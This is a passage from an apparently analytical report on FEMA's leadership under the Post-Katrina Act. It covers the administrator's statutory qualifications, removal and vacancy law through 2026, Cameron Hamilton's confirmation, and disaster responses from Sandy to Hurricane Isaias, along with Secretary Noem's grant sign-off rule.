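Other clauses deal with rank and access. The administrator reports directly to the secretary and earns the same pay as the department's deputy secretary. The administrator is also the principal adviser on emergency management to the President, the secretary and the Homeland Security Council (a White House committee), and must advise any of them on request. But the President doesn't have to request advice, and can choose whether to make the administrator a member of the Cabinet during a disaster.

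The clause on Congress comes closest to giving the administrator real independence. It allows the administrator to make recommendations to Congress on emergency management after informing the secretary, without needing the secretary's permission.

Congress, however, protected the secretary's authority. The paragraph on Cabinet membership ends with a proviso that nothing in it "shall be construed as affecting the authority of the Secretary under this chapter." Read literally, the proviso covers only that paragraph, but the secretary hardly needs it, because the department's basic statute already vests every function of its officers in the secretary. The act assigns many duties to the administrator by name, such as leading the nation's preparations for disasters, and a lawyer could argue that these later, more specific provisions should prevail. Even if that argument succeeded, the administrator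 would still report to the secretary and could coordinate with the Coast Guard and the border agencies only "under the leadership of the Secretary."

In a disaster, FEMA's head could sit in the Cabinet as the secretary's equal and tell the President that the rescue needs more Coast Guard helicopters, but would then have to ask the secretary for them. This arrangement is defensible, since somebody has to be responsible for the whole department. But unless the President steps in, the expert can only advise, and the decision stays with the secretary, who is a generalist.

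Congress protected FEMA more than it protected the agency's head. *Preserving the Federal Emergency Management Agency*, the section of law on FEMA's standing (official text on GovInfo), exempts the agency from the secretary's general power to reorganize DHS. The secretary may not substantially reduce FEMA's functions or its ability to perform them, or divert its assets for continuing use by another part of the department. The secretary may lend FEMA's staff if doing so doesn't reduce the agency's capability.

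These rules would probably have stopped Secretary Tom Ridge from taking away FEMA's grants in 2004. They wouldn't have helped with the planning money that DHS refused to request. The section also names nobody to judge when a reduction becomes substantial.

### The director of CISA

Congress added qualifications for CISA's director in a January 2021 law. The qualifications appear in GovInfo's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*.

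| | FEMA administrator | CISA director |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Demonstrated ability in and knowledge of emergency management and homeland security | Extensive knowledge of at least two of cybersecurity, infrastructure security and security risk management |
| Five years' experience | Executive leadership and management, in any field | Getting government, companies and others to work together on these subjects |
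| Reports to | The secretary, with nobody in between | The secretary |
| Advice to the President | Principal adviser on emergency management | No such title |
| Secretary's power over the agency | May not reorganize it or substantially reduce its functions | May move certain functions around inside it after 60 days' notice to Congress |

The CISA clause is stricter about expertise, since the five years must be in the field. It is looser about management, and someone who had never supervised anyone could qualify. The study of Chilean hospitals suggests that this gap matters, because the gains there came mostly from heads with management training. Neither clause requires experience of managing emergencies, which is probably what an emergency agency needs most. Congress could easily have written "five years of leadership in emergency management."

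### How far Congress may narrow the field

The Constitution's Appointments Clause provides that the President nominates senior officials and appoints them with the Senate's consent, but it doesn't mention qualifications. When Bush signed the act, he also issued a signing statement, which explains how the executive branch will interpret a new law. In *Statement on Signing the Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007*, Bush (2006) objected that the qualifications clause "rules out a large portion of those persons best qualified by experience and knowledge." The executive branch would therefore read the clause consistently with the Appointments Clause. Many people took this to mean that Bush might ignore the qualifications. Members of both chambers protested, and a group of senators wrote that they were "dismayed," according to TerraDaily's *FEMA Signing Statement Blasted*.

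Bush didn't name anyone the clause would exclude. Congress worded the clause so loosely that it is hard to think of many excellent candidates who would fail to meet it.

Bush's other objections got less attention but may have mattered more. The act required the administrator only to inform the secretary when making a recommendation to Congress, but Bush said the executive branch would review and approve any recommendation first. He also objected to provisions directing the President to carry out certain duties "acting through" a particular officer. A signing statement can't change a statute, but an administrator who disregarded this one would have been defying the President.

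Congress creates federal offices by law, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* treats setting "reasonable and relevant qualifications" as part of that power. Judicial support for this view is thin. According to *All the President's Men*, a law review article, the Supreme Court's only comment in favor of such limits is a passage in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about firing a postmaster rather than setting qualifications.

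West, writing in the Yale Law Journal, concludes that the qualifications Congress sets for an office should almost never raise a constitutional problem, while limits on firing almost always should. West reasons that Congress defines an office before anybody holds it, and the President controls whoever holds it afterwards. Nachmany (2020) disagrees about Senate-confirmed posts, arguing that a list of qualifications is only an earlier Senate's opinion about the ideal candidate. If the President nominates somebody who doesn't meet those qualifications and the Senate confirms that person, Nachmany thinks the appointment should stand and courts should decline to review it.

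West's distinction seems sound up to a point. If Congress could require any qualifications it liked, it could write ones that only one person met, and so make the appointment itself. FEMA's clause is far from that limit, since thousands of people presumably satisfy it. But Nachmany may better describe what happens in practice, because it isn't clear who would enforce the clause once the Senate has confirmed someone.

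Qualifications for lower officials avoid most of this trouble. FEMA's ten regional administrators must meet the same standard of knowledge and ability as the agency's head, who appoints them, so the requirement doesn't restrict the President's power to nominate. Congress could set qualifications for more lower officials. This would put experts just below the top, where the Katrina record suggests that they are useful but can't make the biggest decisions.

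### Firing the head

The Post-Katrina Act doesn't restrict the President's power to dismiss FEMA's administrator, even one who meets every requirement. Those who want the administrator to give unwelcome advice might want Congress to add a restriction. The usual form is "for cause" protection, under which the President may fire an official only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

The Supreme Court has now mostly barred Congress from protecting agency heads from being fired by the President. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, and Congress gave similar protection to dozens of other commissions. But in 2020 the Court ruled that the President could fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* recounts. Protection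 for a sole agency head like FEMA's was therefore already in serious doubt.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed Federal Trade Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming any of the permitted reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, so officials who use that power must answer to the President, and they don't really answer to a President who can't fire them. The Court struck down the commissioners' protection against removal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

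The three dissenters objected that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that the decision upset more than a century of practice. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing the Reserve's distinct history, and the dissenters asked why the Reserve should be treated differently.

The Court left open what Congress may do for "inferior officers," who work under a superior such as a department head. FEMA's administrator answers to the secretary and might count as one. However, the exception the Court had previously recognized covered only inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. The administrator runs an agency of more than 21,000 people and so hardly fits that description.

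The ruling also weakens one of the more promising ideas from the research on program ratings, giving agency heads fixed terms. Congress can still write a five-year term into law, but if the President can end it at any time, the term may not give the official the security that presumably made fixed terms useful.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation, take powers back from the executive branch, or set procedures that an agency must follow before acting. For a commission, it can also require a quorum or a supermajority vote. Such rules restrain a president by slowing the agency down, which is especially harmful in an emergency.

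### Filling the post without the Senate

A president who dislikes the qualifications clause can leave the post vacant and put someone in charge temporarily, which is easier than fighting the clause in court.

The Vacancies Act limits who may serve as acting head and for how long, but it mainly restricts the use of the title. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a legal decision, explains how this worked at FEMA. On January 20, 2025, the administrator and the deputy resigned, and President Trump didn't name an acting administrator. Under a DHS order from November 2024, before Trump took office, the most senior person on a list would in that case become the "senior official performing the duties of the administrator," with all of the administrator's powers except those that the law reserves to the officeholder.

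The highest post on that list had been empty since 2020. The next was associate administrator for response and recovery, which doesn't need Senate confirmation. According to DHS, Cameron Hamilton received that job on January 20 and began running FEMA the same day. The administration in effect chose the agency's head by filling a post two levels down.

David Richardson replaced Hamilton in May 2025, and Karen Evans had taken over by December. An acting administrator could have served only until November 18, 2025, but no time limit applied to a senior official performing the administrator's duties. GAO found that neither Hamilton's appointment nor Richardson's had violated the Vacancies Act, because neither man was officially "acting." GAO didn't examine whether they met the qualifications for administrator, or whether Richardson had properly qualified under the DHS order.

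The decision follows the text of the act, but it leaves the time limit with little purpose. Courts may be stricter. In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Kari Lake could not serve as acting head of the U.S. Agency for Global Media, either formally or in fact. If other judges also look at what an official does rather than at the title, they could rule against the FEMA arrangement.

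No court has settled whether a temporary head must meet FEMA's qualifications, and temporary officials can easily leave before a case about them ends. A group of states raised the question in 2025 when they sued to save a disaster-prevention grant program that FEMA had tried to close. They argued that Hamilton and Richardson lacked the required emergency management experience, according to Law&Crime. The judge ruled for the states on the program that December but declined to rule on the two men because both had left, according to Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful*.

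A stand-in can be as expert as a confirmed head. In May 2026 Robert Fenton, who had worked at FEMA for 30 years, took over from Evans, according to NPR's *Trump taps former FEMA director to lead the disaster agency again*. The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell concludes that stand-ins generally hurt an agency's performance and accountability but sometimes bring expertise it needs.

### What long vacancies do to an agency

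At any time, at least 30 percent of the leadership jobs in cabinet departments lack a confirmed appointee, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Recent Academic Research Confirms Detrimental Effects of Leadership Vacancies* (2024). The best evidence on the effects of these vacancies comes from a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agencies and others they worked with.

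In *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, Richardson, Piper and Lewis (2025) combined 4,555 of these ratings into scores for 142 agencies, ranging from −1.96 to 1.41. They counted how many months since January 2017 each agency's top post, or the nearest one above it, had lacked a confirmed official. The average was 18 months out of 42. Each additional year was associated with a score 0.14 to 0.17 lower, after controlling for the President's priorities, the agency's ideological reputation and its staff's skills. Agencies with a vacancy for the whole period scored about 0.50 lower, or two-thirds of a standard deviation.

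Most of the decline comes early in a vacancy. The fitted curve bottoms out at about three years, after which scores may recover, perhaps because people come to treat the acting head as the permanent one. FEMA's recent vacancy lasted about 18 months. For a gap that long, the straight-line estimates imply a score 0.2 to 0.25 lower, and the curved estimates imply one 0.4 to 0.5 lower.

Piper and Lewis (2022), in *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, found a larger gap in executives' ratings of their own agencies. Agencies with vacancies of three to four years scored about one standard deviation lower than those with consistent confirmed leadership. Both papers rely on the same survey, so this finding isn't independent confirmation.

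A vacancy can hurt an agency even though career officials often fill in and career chiefs tend to run programs better. Richardson and his coauthors give the example of Kathleen McGettigan, a career executive who ran the government's personnel office for about five months in 2021. The office had a backlog of retirement claims because its staff processed them by hand. Automating the work would have taken years and needed the help of hundreds of agencies, and nobody was likely to invest in a plan that the next director might drop. A short tenure can therefore cancel out the advantages of experience. Preparing for a catastrophe is also slow and depends on other people's cooperation, so short tenures may hurt it in the same way.

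These are correlations, and only about 9 percent of the executives completed the survey. Presidents may also leave posts empty at agencies that were already doing badly, and the controls address only part of this problem. The survey also had no questions about how the agencies performed in an emergency.

### Does Cameron Hamilton qualify?

In May 2026 Trump nominated Hamilton, whom he had fired as FEMA's temporary head a year earlier, to be the agency's administrator. The Senate confirmed him in August by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on 74 nominees, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). This was the first real chance in Trump's second term to apply the qualifications clause to a FEMA nominee.

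In his *Hamilton HSGAC Written Testimony*, Hamilton (2026) claimed nearly twenty years of experience in leadership, response operations and related work. As a Navy SEAL, he specialized in crisis plans for chemical, biological and radiological terrorism. He then planned for emergencies at the State Department and oversaw standards for more than 4,000 medical and other first responders at DHS. E&E News' *Six things to know about Trump's FEMA nominee* lists him as a supervisory emergency management specialist at State from 2015 to 2020 and director of emergency medical services at DHS from 2020 to 2023. But according to Butler Eagle (2026), he had never been a state or local emergency manager, or led an emergency management agency before his months at FEMA.

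He probably meets the knowledge requirement. His work on emergency planning at the State Department and medical response at DHS both fit a reasonable reading of "emergency management and homeland security," though neither involved a large natural disaster.

Whether Hamilton meets the five-year requirement depends on what counts as "executive leadership and management." He was a director at DHS for about three years and ran FEMA for three and a half months, which leaves him well over a year short. If his five years as a supervisor at the State Department count, he passes easily. Otherwise, he has to rely on his military service or on the government contracting he mentions in his testimony without dates or titles. The clause doesn't define "executive," so a senator could have decided either way in good faith.

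In *Senate Confirms Unqualified Cameron Hamilton to Lead FEMA*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Udvardy (2026) argues that Hamilton is the first administrator since 2006 to lack the required qualifications and five years of experience. Udvardy points out that his five predecessors all had years or decades in emergency management. That comparison is telling, but Congress didn't set that standard. Udvardy also describes all four of FEMA's temporary heads as plainly unqualified, which can't be right about Fenton.

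Hamilton's supporters include two former FEMA administrators, Brock Long and Peter Gaynor, who also advised him. In HSToday's *Cameron Hamilton's Nomination Advances as FEMA Begins Its Next Chapter*, two emergency management professionals concede that he isn't a traditional emergency manager but doubt that FEMA needs one. They value his calm under pressure, his familiarity with the agency and his respect for its career staff. Deanne Criswell, who led FEMA under President Biden, thought he cared about the agency, according to PBS News' *Trump nominates Cameron Hamilton to lead FEMA*. Most of this support concerns whether he would do the job well, which is a separate question from whether he meets the statute's requirements.

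The Senate barely discussed either question. Hamilton shared his hearing on June 17 with ten other nominees. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the FBI had not finished its background check. Democrats pressed Hamilton on staffing cuts and on whether FEMA would treat Democratic states fairly, but the Butler Eagle reported that no senator questioned his suitability for the post. The final vote covered Hamilton and 73 other nominees together, so a senator who thought him unqualified could not vote against him alone.

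## FEMA's performance since the 2006 reform

The Post-Katrina Act has governed FEMA through five administrations, so the years since 2006 are a rough test of how changes in leadership affect the agency under the same law. The confirmed heads who faced the worst hurricanes had all run a state or city emergency agency. From January 2025 to August 2026 the agency had only temporary heads, just one of whom had made a career in emergency management.

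| Disaster | FEMA's head | Background | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Craig Fugate | Directed Florida's emergency agency | About 160 in the United States |
| Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, 2017 | Brock Long | Directed Alabama's emergency agency | Nearly 3,000 from Maria alone, by Puerto Rico's official estimate |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | Deanne Criswell | Ran New York City's emergency agency | At least 250 |
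| Texas floods, July 2025 | David Richardson (temporary) | Former Marine officer, new to disaster management | 138 |
| Hurricane Isaias, 2026 | Cameron Hamilton | Former Navy SEAL who planned for emergencies at the State Department | At least 6 |

The death tolls are very weak evidence of how well FEMA's heads performed. The Texas floods struck before dawn and killed most of their victims within hours, while many of Maria's victims died over the following months, when much of Puerto Rico had no electricity. Official reviews of FEMA's actions are better evidence, though they don't all measure the same things.

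### Fugate, Long and Criswell

FEMA was recovering before Fugate arrived. At Fugate's confirmation hearing in April 2009, Senator Joseph Lieberman called FEMA's responses to Hurricanes Gustav and Ike in 2008 proof of progress (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Nomination of W. Craig Fugate*, 2010). Lieberman had co-written the Post-Katrina Act, so he had a stake in its success. But DHS's inspector general had also testified that FEMA was stronger than ever, partly because of its working relationships inside the department.

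Fugate had been a firefighter, a paramedic and a county emergency manager before running Florida's emergency management agency for eight years, a period with 11 presidentially declared disasters. When Sandy hit New Jersey on October 29, 2012, FEMA already had people and supplies nearby, and President Obama declared major disasters in New York and New Jersey the next day. FEMA later counted more than 17,000 federal personnel at the peak, and the inspector general judged the initial response in New Jersey effective. FEMA still had to borrow staff from the rest of DHS through a volunteer reserve, the Surge Capacity Force. It did so again in 2017 and 2024, according to the House Transportation Committee Democrats' *Stretched Thin* (2026).

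Long had been in the job for about two months when Harvey struck Texas in August 2017. Irma reached Florida on September 10 and Maria reached Puerto Rico ten days later. GAO found that by October, 54 percent of FEMA's deployed staff were working in roles they weren't formally qualified for. It also found that earlier preparation with state officials had helped the response in Texas and Florida.

The response in Puerto Rico went badly. FEMA had already sent out most of its Caribbean warehouse stock in response to Irma. The inspector general later found that the agency lost track of about 38 percent of its shipments to the island, worth an estimated $257 million, and that delivered supplies took an average of 69 days to reach their final destinations.

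Long's qualifications can't explain why the responses in Texas and Florida went better than the one in Puerto Rico, because he ran all three within a month, under the same law. Puerto Rico was far from the mainland, its government was bankrupt, its power grid had collapsed, and FEMA's staff were tired. Its being an island can't be the whole explanation, since Kauai, also an island, got a better response than Florida in 1992. Some of the failure was also within FEMA's control. Having an experienced emergency manager in charge didn't ensure that the agency kept track of shipments, which is ordinary management.

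Criswell, a former firefighter, had also led FEMA teams in the field before running New York City's agency. Helene hit Florida in September 2024 and did some of its worst damage in the mountains of North Carolina. Milton followed less than two weeks later, and FEMA deployed 13,500 employees, according to UA.News' *Experts call Hurricane Isaias a test for FEMA after cuts*, which summarizes a report in The Guardian. GAO found that the affected FEMA regions had never relied so heavily on responders from outside, some of whom came from other active disasters.

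After Hurricane Milton, a supervisor told FEMA workers in Florida to pass over homes displaying Trump signs, and they skipped 11 homes. The inspector general found that this violated policy and that FEMA could have discovered it earlier, because workers had recorded in their notes why they skipped the homes. The agency didn't require senior officials to read those notes, according to Government Executive's *DHS watchdog says Noem-era policy hampered probe into FEMA employees skipping homes* (2026). Like the lost shipments, this case showed a weakness in routine supervision.

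### The temporary heads

Hamilton's first stint leading FEMA lasted 15 weeks. He admitted that he lacked a conventional background and asked former administrators for advice, according to Frank (2026), in *How a fired FEMA leader got a second chance from Trump*. When President Trump talked about abolishing FEMA, Hamilton objected within DHS. DHS officials accused him of leaking details of a private meeting and gave him a polygraph test, which he passed. On May 7, 2025, he told a House member who asked about abolishing FEMA that it was not in the interest of the American people. DHS dismissed him the next day.

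Hamilton's case shows how little the Post-Katrina Act protects an official who performs the advisory duties it assigns. He was a newcomer, yet he gave the unwelcome advice that people hope to get from an expert, which complicates the usual picture of a generalist. Admiration for this may have softened judgments of his record. The Associated Press reported that under Hamilton, FEMA stopped sending staff door to door to find survivors and canceled a multibillion-dollar program to reduce future damage, which a judge later restored.

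Richardson replaced him while continuing to head DHS's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. He had no disaster background and held both jobs during the deadliest flood of 2025. Karen Evans, a specialist in government technology and cybersecurity, succeeded him, followed by Fenton, the FEMA veteran.

Meanwhile, in August 2025, DHS began assigning FEMA staff to immigration enforcement. Most of the details come from House Transportation Committee Democrats, who rely partly on anonymous witnesses, but FEMA confirmed to GAO in writing that the duties included planning support for "arrests, raids, and patrols." Earlier administrations had also reassigned FEMA staff, to help with the arrival of migrants, and FEMA had warned that this wore them out. The 2025 assignments are close to what the economic theory of neglect predicts, since a department under pressure to produce arrests took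 people from a function whose value few would notice until the next catastrophe.

FEMA's staff also fell 22 percent between January 2025 and June 2026, to 20,300, according to Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*. In late 2025 senior DHS officials had told the agency to prepare to cut its workforce roughly in half, despite objections from its managers, according to Northern Plains News (2026), in *Kristi Noem's centralized DHS management faces FEMA ruling, Lewandowski scrutiny*. In September 2026 a federal judge, Susan Illston, ruled that DHS had unlawfully taken over staffing decisions that Congress had given to FEMA. The ruling shows that the agency's legal protections have some force, but it came after thousands of people had left.

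### The secretary's signature

On June 11, 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem began requiring her personal approval for every DHS grant or contract above $100,000. FEMA had previously approved even projects above $1 million itself and notified DHS, Congress and the White House. The new requirement applied in addition to the existing reviews.

The best data on the rule come from an internal DHS tracker that whistleblowers gave to the minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. The tracker listed 1,062 FEMA requests up to September 8, 2025. Noem had approved about 13 percent of them, after an average of three weeks.

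The staff, who work for Democrats, also reported that 1,034 requests had been "delayed" or left pending. That figure can overstate delays, because it would include a request that arrived on September 7 and was not yet late. The true average wait was probably longer than three weeks, since the reported average leaves out requests that were still pending, including those from June.

According to the tracker, about 12 requests arrived per day over those 89 days, and Secretary Noem approved about one and a half per day. Unless the tracker missed a great many approvals, requests arrived about eight times as fast as she approved them, so the backlog kept growing. If so, this is worse than the delays in the queueing example, where the official was busy but could keep up.

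Requests were also delayed before they reached Noem. They started in the FEMA administrator's office, and a series of political appointees had to sign a routing sheet before she saw them, according to The Fiscal Times' *Noem's Spending Reviews Have Delayed Disaster Aid* (2026). Cohen (2026), in *'Shadow administrator' at FEMA part of investigation by DHS internal watchdog*, reported that an outside contractor, Kara Voorhies, acted as a gatekeeper. FEMA officials often couldn't tell whether Voorhies was making decisions herself or passing on what Noem and her adviser Corey Lewandowski wanted. A secretary without time to read a thousand requests needs people to screen them, and those people can end up with much of the power the rule was supposed to give the secretary.

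People also found ways around the line for the secretary's approval. The Senate staff cite press reports that DHS contracts priced at $99,999 became more common. They also cite a ProPublica report that Noem sped up more than $11 million to restore a pier in Naples, Florida, after a campaign donor contacted her. If the ProPublica report is right, a request's place in line depended partly on who could reach the secretary.

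DHS defended the rule as a check on waste. Its spokeswoman said Noem reviewed every contract within 24 hours, though the order required agencies to allow at least five days. Noem told Congress in December 2025 that money was going out "twice as fast" as ever before. Hamilton, by then out of government, wrote that Noem's policies were "delaying the deployment of time sensitive resources," according to NPR.

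The clearest official finding concerns a fairly minor contract for the system that held records of FEMA workers' visits to survivors. The inspector general asked FEMA for those records while auditing the skipped homes. In September 2025 the contractor shut the system down because Noem "did not act on the FEMA request" for funding before the contract lapsed, so the auditors couldn't check whether similar bias had affected other disasters. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, has faced substantiated findings of misconduct, but the dates in this case are easy to verify.

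Trump removed Noem in March 2026, and her handling of contracts was one of the main reasons, according to *DHS internal watchdog launches investigation into handling of contracts under Noem, Lewandowski* (Alvarez, Cohen and Williams, 2026). Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, told senators he would reverse the rule.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

The Guadalupe River flooded on July 4, 2025, and the dead included 27 campers and counselors at a summer camp. President Trump declared a major disaster two days later. Getting the President's attention was therefore not the problem. The delays were in approvals further down:

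- July 3: FEMA's request to extend its call center contract went to DHS.
- July 5: the contract lapsed.
- July 7: Noem approved funding for federal urban search and rescue crews.
- July 10: Noem approved the call center contract.

From July 6 to July 10, FEMA answered about 15,000 of 55,000 calls from survivors, or 27 percent. On July 5, before the contractors left, it had answered nearly all of that day's calls, according to The New York Times. More people called in the following days, which would have strained even a full staff, but the timing makes the contractors' departure by far the most likely cause of the drop in the share of calls answered.

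Waiting three days for a signature was a serious risk, because nobody knew on July 4 how many people were still alive and stranded. Sending rescue crews earlier might not have saved many lives, since most victims died quickly. State, local and Coast Guard teams were already searching.

DHS said it had responded urgently to every call. Richardson told a House subcommittee that the contract had not lapsed and dismissed reports of the failure as "fake news." According to House Transportation Committee Democrats, he confirmed the lapse in his own internal memos and asked for emergency funding to deal with it. So FEMA's head apparently knew about the problem but lacked the authority to solve it himself. A more experienced administrator might have asked earlier or complained more loudly, but would have needed the same approval.

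The argument that a busy secretary will deal with emergencies first was partly right about the Texas floods. Requests related to the floods took an average of 12 days, compared with three weeks for approved requests overall. But the call center request arrived the day before the flood, when it looked like a routine renewal.

### The Review Council and the 2026 season

Trump created a FEMA Review Council to recommend changes. Its May 2026 report proposed a smaller FEMA, with states and local governments leading the response to disasters. Federal money would reach states faster, but fewer disasters would qualify for it. Many of the changes would need an act of Congress.

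The case for concentrating on large disasters is reasonable. FEMA has long spent money and staff on events that cost only a few million dollars, and in June 2026 it was managing recovery under more than 1,000 open declarations, according to UA.News. Handling fewer small disasters could free staff for the next catastrophe, unless the government also cuts staff. States would also have to pay for more of their own recovery. Texas pays only 2 percent of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, and federal funds cover the rest, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026). Texas's emergency chief, who had served on the council, gave legislators that figure.

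FEMA was better prepared at the start of the 2026 hurricane season than it had been a year earlier. Fenton said that a little over 30 percent of its disaster workforce was available, which he considered normal, according to CBS News' *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"* (2026). At the start of the 2025 season, GAO had found only 12 percent of the agency's incident management staff available. Fugate credited Fenton with resuming hiring and training. The Senate then confirmed Hamilton, who took over on August 10. Fugate thought a confirmed head could start new programs, which Fenton could not.

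The season was mild for the Atlantic coast. It produced ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, according to WSB Radio's *Atlantic sees fewest named storms since 2014* (2026). Isaias weakened to a Category 2 storm before it came ashore near Destin, Florida, on October 9. FEMA had sent management teams to Florida and Alabama and stored supplies at an air force base in Montgomery. On the night of landfall, FEMA announced an emergency declaration covering 27 Florida counties, according to Diario Las Américas' *Trump aprueba ayuda federal para 27 condados de Florida* (2026).

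The initial federal response therefore seems to have worked, but Florida handled much of the response itself. The state reported more than 1,600 response missions and had handed out over 250,000 meals within a week, according to FOX 13 News' *DeSantis requests FEMA disaster declaration following Hurricane Isaias damage*. A disaster in a less experienced state would have tested FEMA more.

Recovery money took longer. Florida requested a major disaster declaration on October 15 (Florida Phoenix, *DeSantis seeks 'major disaster' declaration from Trump post-Isaias*, 2026), and Trump approved it on October 27, which was fast by recent standards. Such declarations have taken nearly ten weeks on average in his second term, compared with three weeks or less over the previous two decades (Fisher, *How Trump's disaster aid delays and FEMA cuts*, 2026). In November FEMA announced a first $109 million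 for the state, most of it for emergency response (WFTV, *Florida to receive $109 million from FEMA for Hurricane Isaias recovery efforts*, 2026).

Texans flooded again in July 2026 did worse. Trump approved aid for local governments in 19 counties on September 1, according to FOX 7 Austin's *FEMA refuses assistance to Texans hit by Hill Country flooding* (2026), but in October FEMA refused aid to individuals, saying it had weighed factors such as insurance coverage and the state's finances. Hamilton told state officials the same month that they needed adequate reserves. The 2026 floods killed far fewer people than those of 2025, so the refusal isn't clearly a mistake, but residents waited about three months to learn of it.

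The President decides on declarations, so FEMA's head doesn't deserve all the blame or credit for this. Through May 2026, Trump approved about 82 percent of the requests he answered from states that had voted for him and 44 percent of those from states that hadn't, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's pick to lead FEMA pledges to be 'fair and reasonable'* (2026). The requests may have differed in merit, but Frank notes that in July Trump overrode the agencies and denied aid to four Democratic-led states that met the federal requirements.

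### Which comparisons hold up

Ranking FEMA's heads by how their disasters went would be nearly meaningless because they worked under such different conditions. Sandy hit rich states with large emergency agencies, while Maria hit Puerto Rico, whose government had run out of money. Criswell had thousands more employees than Hamilton did, but she had to respond to Helene and Milton within a month, which was much harder than any month Hamilton faced. No major hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, so there is no way to know how Richardson would have handled one.

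Hiring and training resumed during Fenton's few months in charge, which may be evidence in favor of expert heads. But any new head might have overseen some improvement, because Noem had left by then, the DHS shutdown had just ended, and the hiring freeze ended the same month he took over.

The comparison of Texas, Florida and Puerto Rico in 2017 is more useful because FEMA's head, the law and the President stayed the same. It suggests that local capacity and FEMA's existing stocks and staff can matter more than who leads the agency. Leaders still matter because they help decide how much stock and staff to have, but a leader two months into the job can't have decided much.

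The sign-off rule provides the best evidence because the decision-making process changed on a known date and there is a record of individual requests. The rule affected even the recovery from Helene, which had hit before it took effect. A request for more rental homes for survivors in Georgia went in on June 26, 2025, and Noem approved it on July 30. The tracker has no matching data from before June, so nobody can calculate exactly how much time the rule added. But FEMA hadn't needed the secretary's approval for most such spending before, so any time spent waiting for her signature was new.

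Earlier secretaries ran the same sprawling department and left most of this spending to FEMA, so the rule doesn't show that every secretary with many duties will hold up disaster aid. Noem chose to take over these decisions, partly to spend less, and some requests may have waited because she or her advisers didn't want to approve them. A secretary's other duties do little harm as long as FEMA can act without asking for approval, but under current law a secretary can withdraw much of that freedom with a memo.

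## Running an expert agency inside a larger department

Secretary Noem could impose her sign-off rule because FEMA belongs to a department whose secretary controls most of its spending. Congress can place an expert agency in roughly three ways.

- Ordinary component: the secretary can redirect the agency's money and staff, reorganize it and overrule its head. FEMA was one from 2003 to 2006.
- Semi-autonomous agency: the agency belongs to a department, but a statute puts some of its functions, staff or money beyond the secretary's reach. The Post-Katrina Act made FEMA one.
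- Independent agency: the agency belongs to no department, and its head reports to the President. FEMA was one from 1979 to 2003.

Lawyers also use "independent" for agencies that the President can't easily control, which is a different matter. Knapp, in *Managing an Administrative Emergency*, lists seven marks of this second kind of independence: protection from being fired without cause, a fixed term, a board instead of a single head, a balance of parties on that board, control over lawsuits, freedom to deal with Congress on budgets and legislation, and the power to decide individual cases. An agency can have any number of these. According to Knapp, FEMA has never had one, even when it stood alone. (The 2006 clause that lets its head make recommendations to Congress comes close.)

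Knapp wants an independent FEMA led by a single director, because a board would be too slow in a crisis. The director would serve for six years and could be fired only for cause. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't stop the President from firing such a director at will, but it can still remove FEMA from the control of the secretary of homeland security.

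### The case for the department

An emergency agency needs boats, aircraft and police but rarely has its own. Michael Chertoff argued as secretary of homeland security that the quickest way to get them is for one official to order them from other parts of the same department. Skinner (2009), the department's inspector general, gave Congress examples of such help in *Statement of Richard L. Skinner*, having just reviewed whether FEMA should leave the department. During Hurricanes Gustav and Ike in 2008, Customs and Border Protection guarded shipments of supplies and surveyed the damage from the air, for considerably less than the Pentagon used to charge. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, sent 366 employees to help at 20 sites where FEMA was distributing supplies.

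Agencies in one department can also practice together. The Coast Guard and FEMA held 13 joint exercises from 1999 to 2002 and 59 from 2003 to 2006. Some of this increase would presumably have happened without a shared department, since the later period followed the September 11 attacks and included Hurricane Katrina.

An independent FEMA could still get help from the Coast Guard, because the President can direct any federal agency in a disaster. FEMA would just have to persuade another department or go through the White House. Skinner's examples show that sharing a department is useful, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

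The argument for planning for all hazards together is probably better. A fire chief sends the same crews to a bombing and a tornado, so Skinner thought the federal government should prepare for both in one place. Before 2003 it had separated "crisis management" (stopping an attack) from "consequence management" (dealing with the damage), which led to duplicate command structures. Skinner predicted that if FEMA left, DHS would have to build a second FEMA, because it couldn't do its job without preparedness and response. By then FEMA had also taken over almost all of the department's grants, and the department's components shared financial, computer and purchasing systems that would be hard to separate.

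The secretary also has political weight, which could have brought in the Pentagon sooner during Katrina. With these advantages, the case for the department looks respectable, but it assumes that the secretary will send help to the emergency agency. A secretary who can lend border agents to FEMA also has considerable power to take staff from it, as DHS did in 2025 when it assigned FEMA employees to immigration enforcement. Skinner hardly considers this possibility in his testimony.

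### What the merger did to older duties

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, take a much darker view of the merger. They ask why President Bush, who at first opposed a homeland security department, ended up proposing such an enormous one. They argue that he did so partly to avoid losing a major fight with Congress, and partly because the White House wanted to weaken some of the agencies' older duties, or "legacy mandates," such as protecting fisheries. Giving these agencies new security duties but no new money would force them to neglect the old ones, and nobody would have to defend the cuts in public.

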